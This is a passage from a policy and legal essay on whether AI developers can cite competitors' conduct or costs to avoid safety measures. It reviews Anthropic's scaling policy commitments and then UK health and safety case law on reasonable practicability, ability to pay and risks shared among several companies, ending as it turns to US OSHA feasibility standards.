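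However, Anthropic assigns the ratings itself, and the additional duties begin only when it concludes that the absolute risk is high, so an optimistic assessment keeps it out of the procedure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. Among other objections, METR said that a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was itself less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

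Outside reviewers could correct a rating that was too low. Since April the trust has been able to request an external review, but Mowshowitz reports that it did not request one in August. Without such a request, Anthropic must obtain a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is too heavily redacted to judge.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic also made some promises that depend directly on what its competitors do. They are in Appendix A of the policy:

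| Scenario | Evidence required | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
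| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first scenario preserves part of the old promise. A company with a long lead can give up some of it for safety, so it can't use the risk of falling behind as an excuse for refusing. In the third scenario, a rival's safeguard is evidence against the cost argument, because it shows that a company in the same market can afford it. Here Anthropic promises more than British law would require, since the law doesn't oblige a company to match one careful rival.

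None of the scenarios requires Anthropic to delay in a close race where even one competitor is careless. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning, because that is the race it fears losing. But it also means the second commitment no longer applies if a single company has poor safeguards. The first two commitments can also lapse if Anthropic is unsure whether a scenario applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April it revised the policy to make clear that it remained free to do so.

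The first two commitments also apply only to highly capable models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but couldn't automate AI research, would trigger neither. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends stronger security for the industry but doesn't commit to providing it on its own.

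### After the threshold

Anthropic has redefined the threshold for automated research more than once. Under version 3.4, apparently the latest as of early December 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due largely to automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models' effective scale normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

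In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy.

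Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly which of the scenarios in Appendix A, if any, now applies. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has a highly capable model in the required sense, because the second route to the threshold depends on the speed of progress, not the abilities of any particular model. Expecting to have such a model soon might be enough for the first scenario, which includes models that Anthropic will "imminently develop".

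The rest of the first scenario is harder to satisfy. In August, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic was essentially in the lead. OpenAI released Astra in September, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. The second scenario requires every such competitor to have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Given METR's criticism of Anthropic's own February report, it would be surprising if they all did. The most likely reading is that Anthropic has crossed its most serious threshold and that Appendix A does not oblige it to delay anything.

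Some of Anthropic's duties apply regardless of what competitors do. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all its critical development work, use AI systems to check those logs for problems, and systematically test its models' alignment. A heavily redacted Risk Report covering a highly capable model would now need an outside reviewer.

In October, Mowshowitz took the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own. At the end of November, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks and presented it as voluntary.

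## UK law: why a company's finances do not lower the standard

Anthropic decided for itself whether it could afford to delay training. A duty holder under UK safety law has less freedom, because it may consider what a precaution costs but not its own ability to pay. The cost argument tends to confuse the two. A company that says it can't afford a filter while its rivals do without one is mostly making a claim about itself rather than about what the filter costs.

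### The roadway at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from its side and killed him. His employer was the National Coal Board, the public body that had owned almost all of Britain's coal mines since 1947. The Board had neither propped nor lined the side, which was very hard fireclay. The fireclay concealed a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that doesn't bind to the material around it, in this case a fossilised tree.

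The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. If a roadway collapsed, the owner was liable unless it could prove that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board argued that the side had been strong and firm and had shown no sign of the defect. It added that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would be far too expensive.

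This made the precaution look unaffordable by greatly overstating its size. The court was concerned only with the roads that needed support, and the Board couldn't identify those without assessing the roads. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary of the judgment, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this roadway, although more than half the existing roads already had artificial support.

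Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice before the accident, which the Board hadn't done at all. The lawyers Elliott and Appleby, who are critical of the gross disproportion test, point out that Asquith acknowledged there was too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice. The test therefore didn't decide the case that made it famous, and the Board lost because it had to prove its defence and lacked the evidence to do so. A developer would be in much the same position if it left out a safeguard because rivals had none, without working out what the safeguard would cost or prevent.

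The rule that a company's wealth is irrelevant was not clearly stated until fifty years after *Edwards*, the case sometimes credited with it. The Board also had no domestic competitor, so the judges had no reason to consider what rivals were doing.

### A precaution the court did not require

In 1954 the House of Lords decided for the employer on rather similar facts in *Marshall v Gotham*. ICLR's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952), the law report of the earlier appeal, records that marl fell from the roof of a gypsum mine and killed a workman. The cause was slickenside, a smooth surface inside the rock along which a block can slip. The company had a duty to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable. It didn't use props, and it tested the roof by tapping for loose rock, which could not reveal this defect.

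Lord Reid concluded that props were not required because the danger was very rare and they would have involved considerable trouble and expense. They would also have fallen well short of complete protection and might have given the miners a false sense of security. But he cautioned that where lives are at stake, a court should not lightly find a practicable precaution unreasonable.

Lord Reid also accepted that the expense of props would not have been prohibitive. The company did not have to install them because it had a system for finding dangerous rock and props would have added little to it, and neither reason depended on the company's profits.

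A developer could use *Marshall* to defend leaving out a filter that any competent attacker can get around, particularly if the filter would make its staff less watchful. The developer would need evidence that the filter was that weak. A rival's lack of a filter would not be such evidence, since the rival might have left out a good one to save money.

### What regulators say about ability to pay

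ONR tells inspectors that it "does not consider a dutyholder’s ability to afford a risk reduction measure", and it holds every duty holder to the same standard whatever its size, resources or influence. HSE took the same position in its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, which it has since archived. Under those guidelines, a company's financial position and the viability of a particular project were not legitimate factors in assessing the cost of a measure. HSE reasoned that it had to give duty holders a level playing field.

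Australia's workplace safety law uses almost the same test, and the advice there goes further. Safe Work Australia's *The Meaning of ‘Reasonably Practicable’* has a section headed "Capacity to pay is not relevant". If two companies face the same hazard in similar situations, the poorer one can't give people less protection because it is poorer. A company that can't afford a control the test requires should not carry on the activity that creates the hazard. This is advice and not a ruling, because Safe Work Australia is a national policy body with no enforcement powers.

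In *R v Howe*, a criminal case reported in 1999, the Court of Appeal explained the reason for the rule. If the care a company had to take depended on its financial strength, an employee of a small company could face more danger than an employee of a large one. The same reasoning seems to cover members of the public, since an attack harms its victims just as much when the company that failed to prevent it had thin margins.

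A second reason, which bears more directly on competition, is to keep a level playing field. If the law excused companies that couldn't afford a precaution, the company with the weakest finances would owe the least protection and could use the money it saved to undercut its competitors. Their margins would shrink until they qualified for the excuse too. Competition would steadily lower the legal standard, even though the hazard and the cost of controlling it had stayed the same.

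Elliott and Appleby accept that the reasoning in *Howe* covers public bodies, but argue that the case shouldn't apply to them. Parliament sets the health service's budget, and they think safety law can't sensibly require spending that conflicts with Parliament's decision. Even if they are right, a private developer can't easily use the same argument, because it can raise prices, find investors or withdraw the product, whereas a hospital can't decide to stop treating patients.

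### Two developers and one filter

Suppose two developers have models that pose the same biological risk. The same filter would cost either of them £8 million a year and remove risk valued at £2 million a year. The risk is grave enough to justify a disproportion factor of 10.

| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | £1 billion | £50 million |
| Profit before the filter | £300 million | £5 million |
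| Profit margin | 30% | 10% |
| Cost of the filter | £8 million | £8 million |
| Value of the risk removed | £2 million | £2 million |
| Ratio of cost to benefit | 4 | 4 |
| Must install the filter? | Yes | Yes |
| Result after the filter | £292 million profit | £3 million loss |

The smaller developer must install the filter even though doing so puts it into loss. It might look for a cheaper filter that works as well, or train the dangerous knowledge out of the model, but it can't choose a worse filter because of the price. In its withdrawn note on ALARP decisions, HSE said that the legal test ruled out accepting a less protective option because it was significantly cheaper.

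The rule also limits what a rich company has to do. If the filter cost £30 million a year, the ratio would be 15 and neither developer would have to install it, even though the larger one could pay for it with a tenth of its profit.

A developer's size can still matter if it affects the risk. If the smaller developer had so few users that the filter removed risk worth only £500,000, its ratio would be 16 and it could leave the filter out. But risk does not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of users, since a catastrophic attack may need only one determined customer, who could choose a small supplier.

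### Costs that count, and customers lost to a rival

A duty holder can still argue that a measure costs too much, and can count lost profit as well as the price of buying, installing and running it. ONR's example is a power station that has to shut down while engineers fit new equipment. If the station was going to close for maintenance anyway, the operator can count only the extra time.

Delays to AI releases would work the same way. Suppose that testing a filter delays a launch by six weeks, at £2 million of lost profit a week, but that the developer would have spent four of those weeks waiting for computing capacity anyway. The testing then accounts for £4 million of lost profit, not £12 million. If some customers buy the product later, the figure is lower still.

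When calculating the cost of a safety measure, the duty holder must also subtract whatever it gains from the measure. HSE's withdrawn note set benefits such as lower replacement costs against the expense of the measure. In *How to Determine What Is Reasonably Practicable* (2013), Safe Work Australia likewise expects companies to deduct savings from fewer incidents and lower staff turnover. A developer that counts annoyed subscribers as a cost of its filter should therefore deduct the business it gains from banks and hospitals that choose its model because of the filter.

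ONR makes one small allowance for a company's means, accepting that setting priorities and having the means to carry out measures can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" of a precaution. This would probably help a developer with five security engineers and ten urgent jobs, though it seems more like a reason to do the jobs in a sensible order than to leave some out.

Losing customers to an unfiltered rival is a harder case. In the earlier example, a filter cost £20 million a year and removed risk worth £10 million, and the developer also lost £40 million of yearly profit to such a rival. Counting that full loss as a cost raised the ratio of cost to risk removed from 2 to 6. Neither ONR nor Safe Work Australia discusses a loss of this kind.

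There is a respectable argument for counting the money a developer loses because of the filter, since that loss is as real as the cost of the computing. It also can't matter that a competitor gains the money, because when a nuclear station shuts down, other generators sell the electricity, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still lets the operator count its lost profit.

The nuclear operator would lose that profit even if every other generator were perfectly safe, whereas part of the AI developer's loss exists only because a rival has left out the same precaution. If that part counted, people would get less protection from a company with careless competitors than from an identical company with careful ones. This is very close to the result the court rejected in *Howe*, where protection would have depended on the company's finances rather than on its market.

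It would also let companies excuse one another. Suppose £10 million of the lost profit comes from customers who dislike refusals so much that they would stop using AI models if every developer had a filter. The other £30 million comes from customers who leave only because an unfiltered model is available. If every developer had a filter, the sacrifice would be £30 million and the ratio would be 3, so with a disproportion factor of 5 they would all have to keep their filters. But if no developer had a filter and each could count the full £40 million of lost profit, the ratio would be 6 and none would have to add one.

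A developer can probably count the £10 million but not the £30 million. In this example, the distinction matters only if the disproportion factor is between 3 and 6.

This view is harder to accept when the rival is abroad and no regulator can make it comply, because the loss may be permanent. Elliott and Appleby worry that the gross disproportion test could force British firms into "irrational and uncompetitive expenditure", but they propose a lower threshold for every firm, not an exception for those with foreign competitors. American regulators deal with part of this problem by judging affordability for a whole industry.

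### Where a company's finances do count

In *Howe*, the court treated the company's means as irrelevant to guilt but gave them considerable weight in setting the fine. Howe was a small engineering firm whose worker had died from an electric shock. The Court of Appeal cut its fines from £48,000 to £15,000 because of its limited resources. It also said that a fine should be large enough to make managers and shareholders take safety seriously, and that a deliberate breach for profit makes the offence considerably worse.

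The Sentencing Council's guideline for England and Wales, which took effect in February 2016, turns this into a series of steps. The court first assesses how blameworthy the company was and how much harm it risked, then uses its turnover to find a starting point for the fine. For a highly culpable offence in the most serious harm category, the 2016 starting point was £160,000 for a company with a turnover of up to £2 million, and £2.4 million for one with a turnover of £50 million or more. The court then considers the company's profitability and whether the fine would put it out of business, which the guideline allows for in bad cases.

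A developer with thin margins could therefore pay a smaller fine than a rich one for the same breach. Citing competitive pressure might not help it much, however, because the guideline lists cost-cutting at the expense of safety as an aggravating factor. A company that says it dropped a filter to match a rival's prices comes close to admitting that it cut costs in this way.

Finances can also affect the duty itself when the defendant didn't create the hazard. In *Goldman v Hargrave*, reported in 1967, lightning had set fire to a gum tree on Goldman's land in Western Australia. He had the tree cut down but left it to burn itself out. A few days later the wind revived the fire and carried it onto his neighbours' land. The Privy Council, on appeal from Australia, held him liable because he could have put the fire out with little effort or expense.

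The judges added that the standard for a landowner in this position depends on the landowner's own circumstances, including physical ability and money, because the landowner neither created the hazard nor asked for it. An AI developer has chosen to build its model and sells it for profit, so this reason for leniency does not apply. The operator of a small file-sharing site who discovers that a stranger has uploaded a dangerous model would have a much stronger claim to leniency.

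### Ordinary practice and greater knowledge

Industry practice can also help a defendant by showing what a reasonable company would have known and done at the time. The Supreme Court considered this in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a claim by workers whose hearing had suffered in noisy knitting factories. An official code of practice from 1972 had set a limit of 90 decibels, averaged over the working day. The dispute was about exposure between 85 and 90 decibels, which could still damage some people's hearing.

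The court held, by three to two, that ordinary employers who had followed the code were not liable for exposure at those levels before 1990, when stricter regulations took effect. Their defence was stronger than "everyone else was doing it" because they had followed a standard that the government published after looking at the risk.

The courts also set conditions on relying on common practice, based on a 1968 judgment, *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold*. An employer may generally follow a recognised practice that has worked without mishap for a substantial time, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. It must keep reasonably up to date as knowledge develops, and if it knows more about the danger than the average employer, it may have to do more. The trial judge in *Baker* applied this last rule to two of the larger companies, which had understood the risk sooner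 than most, and expected them to act from 1985.

A leading AI developer tests its own models, often finds out about a dangerous ability before anyone else, and publishes some of the results, so it could hardly rely on the practices of competitors who had run no such tests. A company is also responsible for what it ought to have known, which limits any advantage from avoiding tests. A developer that skipped tests its competitors routinely ran would be open to a claim on that ground.

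HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* recognises an unwritten industry practice only if it is well defined and established, and takes proper account of the risk, the sacrifice and what is technically feasible. Even a recognised practice may not be enough where a single event could harm large numbers of people. HSE would be unlikely to recognise a habit of releasing models without filters because competitors do so.

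In its short guide to ALARP, HSE accepts that a company may relax a higher standard it has set itself, as long as it still meets the standard HSE recognises as sufficient. This advice does favour a developer that wants to retreat from its own promises, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause looks a little like this. But AI has no recognised standard for a company to fall back on, and a company can't discard what it has already learned about the danger.

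### Lord Mance's doubt about gross disproportion

*Baker* also contains the most prominent judicial criticism of the gross disproportion test. Lord Mance, one of the majority, called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", since the statute asks only whether the employer did all that was reasonably practicable. There was some precedent for this in *Marshall*, where Lord Oaksey asked whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were disproportionate to the risk, without adding "grossly". The two dissenting judges in *Baker* referred to the gross disproportion test. Later in 2011, the Court of Appeal could have settled the matter in a criminal appeal but left it open.

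Elliott and Appleby would go further than Lord Mance. They suggest that an employer should be criminally liable only for omitting a measure that costs less than about £500,000 for each death it prevents, a third of the £1.5 million at which the Department for Transport then valued preventing a death. They argue that a crime requires a more serious lapse than a civil claim, and that a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But they also explain that once the prosecution has shown that people were exposed to a risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, so it is hard to see why doubt about the cost of a measure should favour the employer.

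Lord Mance's criticism has not changed how regulators work. ONR was still applying gross disproportion in October 2025, and Australia has written the phrase into its legislation, so there it is part of the statute and not a gloss on it. Regulators aren't alone in favouring safety. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that when English judges weigh costs against benefits, they often require a precaution unless its costs are disproportionately, and not just marginally, greater than its benefits.

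If Lord Mance's view prevailed, the cost argument would succeed more often. The filter in the table, which costs four times the value of the risk it removes, might no longer be compulsory. That would equally excuse the developer with £300 million in profit and the one with £5 million.

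## UK law: whose risk a company must reduce

A company must weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk the precaution removes. The small-effect argument depends on measuring the reduction in total risk from all companies, rather than in the risk the company itself creates.

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* suggests that a company must reduce the risk its own business creates. It requires every employer "to conduct his undertaking" so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, people it doesn't employ "who may be affected thereby are not thereby exposed to risks" of injury or illness. "His undertaking" is the employer's own business, not its industry, and both uses of "thereby" refer to how the employer runs that business. The section does not mention risks from anyone else.

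This wording also affects the defence under section 40, which requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more "to satisfy the duty or requirement". Since the duty concerns exposure from the employer's own business, the natural measure of a precaution's benefit is how much of that exposure it removes. HSE also treats the reduction in risk as the benefit, though its short guide to ALARP doesn't cover a risk that reappears through another company.

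### What belongs to the undertaking

In June 1990 a contractor's employee, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining inside a tank at Associated Octel's chemical plant in Ellesmere Port. He was using acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and ignited the vapour. The flash fire burned him badly. Octel argued that it wasn't responsible because it had no right to control how an independent contractor did its work.

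The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996), Lord Hoffmann said the question was simply whether the activity was part of Octel's undertaking, which is a question of fact in each case. Octel's undertaking was running a chemical plant, which includes having the tanks repaired. Octel therefore had to impose any conditions on the contractor that were necessary and reasonably practicable.

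On this approach, an AI developer's undertaking would probably include selling access to its model, releasing the weights, and hiring another firm to run its filter. It would not include a rival's release, which the developer neither commissions nor carries out. The developer therefore has no duty under section 3 to reduce the rival's risk. It would be odd if the rival's risk could still lower the standard for the risk the developer must reduce.

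A developer might also say that the danger comes from the criminal who misuses its model, but the Court of Appeal rejected a similar defence from Veolia, a waste company, in 2011. One of Veolia's trucks was following an agency worker who was picking litter on the verge of the A228. The truck pulled partly onto the road to get round an obstruction, and a lorry struck it and pushed it into the worker, who died. Veolia argued that the risk came from a stranger's negligent driving, which it couldn't control. As The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* explains, the risk had to be materially related to the company's activities, and the risk of working beside traffic clearly was.

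### What counts as a risk

The prosecution does not need to show that anyone was hurt. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings, but nobody had caught the disease. The Court of Appeal held that the possibility of danger was enough, and Lord Justice Steyn thought a narrower reading would greatly weaken a central part of the Act. A model that could help someone make a pathogen could therefore expose the public to a risk before anyone tried to use it that way.

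*R v Chargot* (2008) arose from the death of Shaun Riley, who was driving a dumper truck at work. According to Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse*, the dispute was whether prosecutors had to identify particular acts or omissions, or only prove that there was a risk of injury. The House of Lords held that they had to prove only that the employer had not achieved the result the Act requires. The employer must then show, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more.

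Lord Hope added that when someone has been injured at work, the facts alone will usually indicate a breach. If nobody has, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty. A case about a missing AI filter would probably be one without an injury, and the developer's own tests might supply much of the evidence. A company that had classified its model as significantly helpful for making biological weapons would struggle to argue that the risk was fanciful.

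The next year, in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), the Court of Appeal applied *Chargot* to a case about electric gates. A nine-year-old boy had leaned through a gap beside the gates and pressed the exit button, and the gates crushed him as they opened. The installer relied on evidence that putting the button there was common practice, and the trial judge found that it had no case to answer. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said the prosecution had to prove that the installer had exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that it had caused the boy's death.

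This makes the small-effect argument harder to use, because "the attack would have happened anyway" is mainly a claim about causation, and under section 3 causation matters mostly at sentencing. A developer could seek a smaller fine by offering evidence that its filter would have made no difference.

The Court of Appeal also said in *EGS* that the prosecution need not prove that the risk was foreseeable. It shifted slightly in the Veolia judgment, accepting that foreseeability of danger is relevant to whether a risk exists. That might help a developer whose model had an ability nobody could have predicted, but it would not help much with known abilities. The court added that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

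*R v Porter* (2008) shows the lower limit of the risks the Act covers. A young child died after jumping from steps between two school playgrounds, and a jury convicted the headmaster. Estates Gazette reports that an expert with 30 years' experience had never seen such well-built external steps scrutinised under the Act. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the prosecution had to prove a real risk, not a fanciful or hypothetical one. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope approved the decision but called the case exceptional.

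### If the same help is available elsewhere

The small-effect argument is most persuasive when a developer applies it to the word "exposed". Suppose anyone can already download an unprotected model that gives the same help with a pathogen. The developer could say that its own release did not change the danger to the public, and so exposed nobody to risk. Most people wouldn't say that a bookshop endangers its neighbours by stocking a chemistry textbook that every library has. It also seems harsh to convict a company for omitting a precaution that would have protected no one.

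*Porter* offers less support than it seems to. A passage of the judgment quoted in *Regina v Porter* lists many other places in the playgrounds from which a child might jump, including walls, a fire escape and other flights of steps. The court mentioned them because none had ever caused a problem, which suggested that jumping off things was an ordinary part of a child's life. It was not suggesting that the child would otherwise have jumped from one of them. The bookshop is similar, since people have lived with chemistry textbooks for a long time. If the libraries had been lending out tested instructions for making nerve gas, that would be a poor excuse for the bookshop.

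The wording of section 3 provides a more general answer. It covers the risks to which an employer's own business exposes people, and two businesses can expose the same person to the same danger. If the Science Museum's neighbour had also had an infected cooling tower, then on the developer's reading each could have cited the other's tower, and neither would have exposed anyone to a risk, even though people in the street were breathing air from both.

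The closest authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015). After the 2007 terrorist attack on Glasgow Airport, C-T Aviation redesigned the roads at Luton Airport to keep public vehicles away from the terminal. Passengers walking to or from the new drop-off area then had to cross an access road. In May 2009 a lorry killed Mary Whiting on one of the crossings. The crossing had no give-way lines and was narrower than a public zebra crossing would have had to be. A gap in the railings also let people step into the road beside the crossing.

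C-T Aviation argued that society tolerates the risk of crossing a road, and that this crossing was like many others. The Court of Appeal replied that the issue was whether this crossing, with its particular features, exposed people to a material risk. It also saw "considerable force" in the prosecution's argument that similar risks outside an employer's undertaking could not be a complete answer, because that would rewrite the statutory test. Comparisons with places where standards were lower could, in the prosecutor's phrase, lead to a "race to the bottom". C-T Aviation's conviction and £70,000 fine stood. The jury had also convicted the airport's operator under section 3 over the same road layout, so neither company escaped liability because the other was also at fault.

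This strongly supports judging each developer by its own model, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. C-T Aviation argued that other crossings were equally dangerous, not that the same lorry would have killed Mrs Whiting somewhere else if its crossing had been safer. An AI developer would be making the second kind of argument, which the court did not have to consider. The court's remarks about comparisons were also an addition to its main reasoning.

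### When several sources contribute to one injury

Victims of an attack cannot sue under section 3 itself, so they would have to bring an ordinary civil claim, for example in negligence, and prove causation. Usually that means showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach, which is in doubt if the attacker could have used a competitor's model instead.

The main exception comes from the House of Lords' *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956). Wardlaw spent eight years smoothing steel castings at a foundry and contracted pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from silica dust. Some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and nobody then knew how to stop it escaping. The rest came from swing grinders, and only this dust involved a breach of duty, because the company had allowed the grinders' extraction ducts to become blocked.

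The Lords upheld Wardlaw's award of £2,000. Lord Reid found that the disease came from both kinds of dust, and held that it was enough for the grinder dust to have made a material contribution, meaning one that was more than negligible. In a later House of Lords case, *McGhee v National Coal Board*, a judge relied on *Bonnington* for the point that the claimant need not prove that the defendant's share would have caused the injury by itself.

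This would help victims if an attacker had used several models, for example by getting one step from a protected model and the next from a rival's. Each developer might then have made a material contribution, and none could escape liability just because the others had also contributed.

It is less clear that the rule would help if the attacker used only one model but could have used another. In *Bonnington*, Wardlaw breathed in both kinds of dust, whereas a rival's model that the attacker never opened is more like dust in a different factory. The developer's contribution would be obvious, but the developer could still argue that the attack would have happened without its model. According to Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023), the Court of Appeal has held that a wrongdoer can be liable for the whole of an indivisible injury even if it might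 have happened anyway. But this is only a partial exception to the usual test. The claimant must first prove that the substance or conduct can cause that kind of injury. In the case before the court, a man who developed Parkinson's disease after working with a solvent lost because the science was uncertain.

The law goes further for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. According to Lord Phillips's summary of the rule, quoted in a judgment published by The National Archives, everyone who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos is jointly and severally liable for the disease, so the victim can recover full damages from any of them. Without this rule, each employer could blame the others and the victim might get nothing. The same worry applies to AI, but the rule is an exception made mainly for one disease, and a court would need a lot of persuading to extend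 it.

### What the courts have not decided

No court appears to have decided whether the availability of a substitute defeats a charge under section 3. A developer could cite the substitute to deny that it had exposed anyone to a risk, but the statutory wording and *C-T Aviation* weigh against that argument. Or it could admit the exposure and argue under section 40 that the filter was not reasonably practicable because its real benefit was tiny. The second argument seems more promising. The wording still favours looking at the risk the developer itself creates, but a judge might hesitate to require a very expensive filter after hearing convincing evidence that everyone it stopped would use another model.

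It is also unclear whether the duty covers deliberate misuse. The lorry driver in the Veolia case was careless, whereas someone who builds a biological weapon means to kill people, and a court might think such a crime too remote from the developer's business. The Act also applies mainly within Great Britain, and most leading developers train and run their models elsewhere.

HSE has given no sign that it wants to test any of this. Board minutes from HSE (2026) record that inspectors are alert to employers' use of AI and that employers must manage the workplace risks it creates. These statements concern organisations that use a model, such as a warehouse or hospital, not the company that released it.

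### Societal risk is not the industry's total

In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE defines societal risk as the relationship between how often an event happens and how many people it affects. Assessors calculate it for an installation, partly from the largest number of people that one accident there could kill. Despite its name, it isn't the total risk from every chemical company in the country.

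*Reducing risks, protecting people* sets the limit for a disaster that kills 50 people at one in 5,000 a year. The chemical-sites guidance uses this limit and extends it to larger accidents by assuming that it falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. The limit would be one in 50,000 a year for 500 deaths and one in 500,000 a year for 5,000 deaths.

These figures can give a very different result from the limits on individual risk. Suppose a model created a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 5,000 people in Britain. In a population of nearly 70 million, the average person's yearly risk of dying in such an attack would be about one in 14 million, well inside HSE's broadly acceptable band. But the chance of the attack would be 500 times the extended limit for a disaster of that size. The limit doesn't apply directly to such attacks, but the example shows how a company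 that tested only individual risk could overlook the risk of a catastrophe.

Even a societal-risk limit wouldn't control an industry's total risk. If five developers each created half the tolerable risk of a disaster, each would be within its limit, but together they would create two and a half times the tolerable risk. HSE has a partial precedent for considering several sites together, because it based its disaster limit on the cluster of sites at Canvey Island.

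An explosion at one chemical plant can set off another next door, and regulators designate groups of sites where this "domino effect" is possible. HSE describes an approach in which chemical operators show, among other things, which nearby installations an accident could spread to and which could start an accident on their own site. A neighbour's hazard therefore gives an operator more to consider and doesn't excuse it from fitting its own safety valves. An AI developer could likewise ask, for example, whether someone could use a rival's unprotected model to find ways around its own filter, or whether thieves could use its stolen weights to improve a more dangerous model.

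### What each measure leaves out

Own risk and total risk can move in different directions:

| What the developer does | Own risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a filter, and the people it stops give up | Falls | Falls |
| Adds a filter, and the people it stops use an equally capable unfiltered model | Falls | Stays the same |
| Withdraws its model, and its users move to a more dangerous one | Falls | Rises |
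| Gives its filter to a rival that had none | Stays the same | Falls |

A developer that counts only the risk from its own models ignores harm that it has moved elsewhere. It would give itself full credit for withdrawing a fairly safe model, even if that left the model's users less protected. It would not count the benefit of giving its filter to a rival, even though that could do more good than improving a filter that already works well.

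A worse problem with counting only total risk is that it can excuse every developer for a danger they could largely prevent together. Suppose five developers sell equally dangerous models without filters, and an attacker would use any of them. Filters on all five could prevent most of the attacks, but each developer can truthfully say that its filter alone would prevent nothing, because four unfiltered models would remain. Large emitters of greenhouse gases have made much the same argument in climate cases.

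A legal duty therefore seems better based on the risk from a developer's own model than on the total risk from all models. A developer can test and control its own model far more easily than it can predict where its users will go. If every developer reduces its own risk, the total also falls, but if each waits until its filter alone would change the total, they may all wait indefinitely.

Total risk is more useful as a check on precautions that might do harm. To justify leaving out a filter on this ground, a developer would have to show that the filter would push users towards something worse, not just equally bad. Section 40 appropriately puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows more than a prosecutor about who its users are and why they leave. But this check can only prevent precautions that would increase total risk. If the more dangerous model is already on sale, reducing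 its risk is a job for its own developer, or for a government with power over that developer.

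## US workplace standards: affordability judged for a whole industry

American regulators consider competition mainly when they write a safety rule for a whole industry, and much less when they enforce the rule against one company. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor writes workplace safety and health rules through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). For toxic materials and harmful physical agents, section 6(b)(5) requires the Secretary to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health.

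Congress included the word "feasible" because some senators feared that the bill would otherwise demand absolute safety. Senator Dominick warned that an early draft, applied literally, could "close every business in this nation", according to the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan*. The final wording did not specify how much financial damage a standard could do and still be feasible, so the courts decided that in cases about asbestos, lead and cotton dust.

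### What an industry must be able to survive

In 1972 OSHA cut the limit for asbestos dust from five fibres per millilitre of air to two, but gave employers until July 1976 to comply. Its research adviser, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, had suggested July 1974. Unions sued, arguing among other things that OSHA should not have considered employers' costs.

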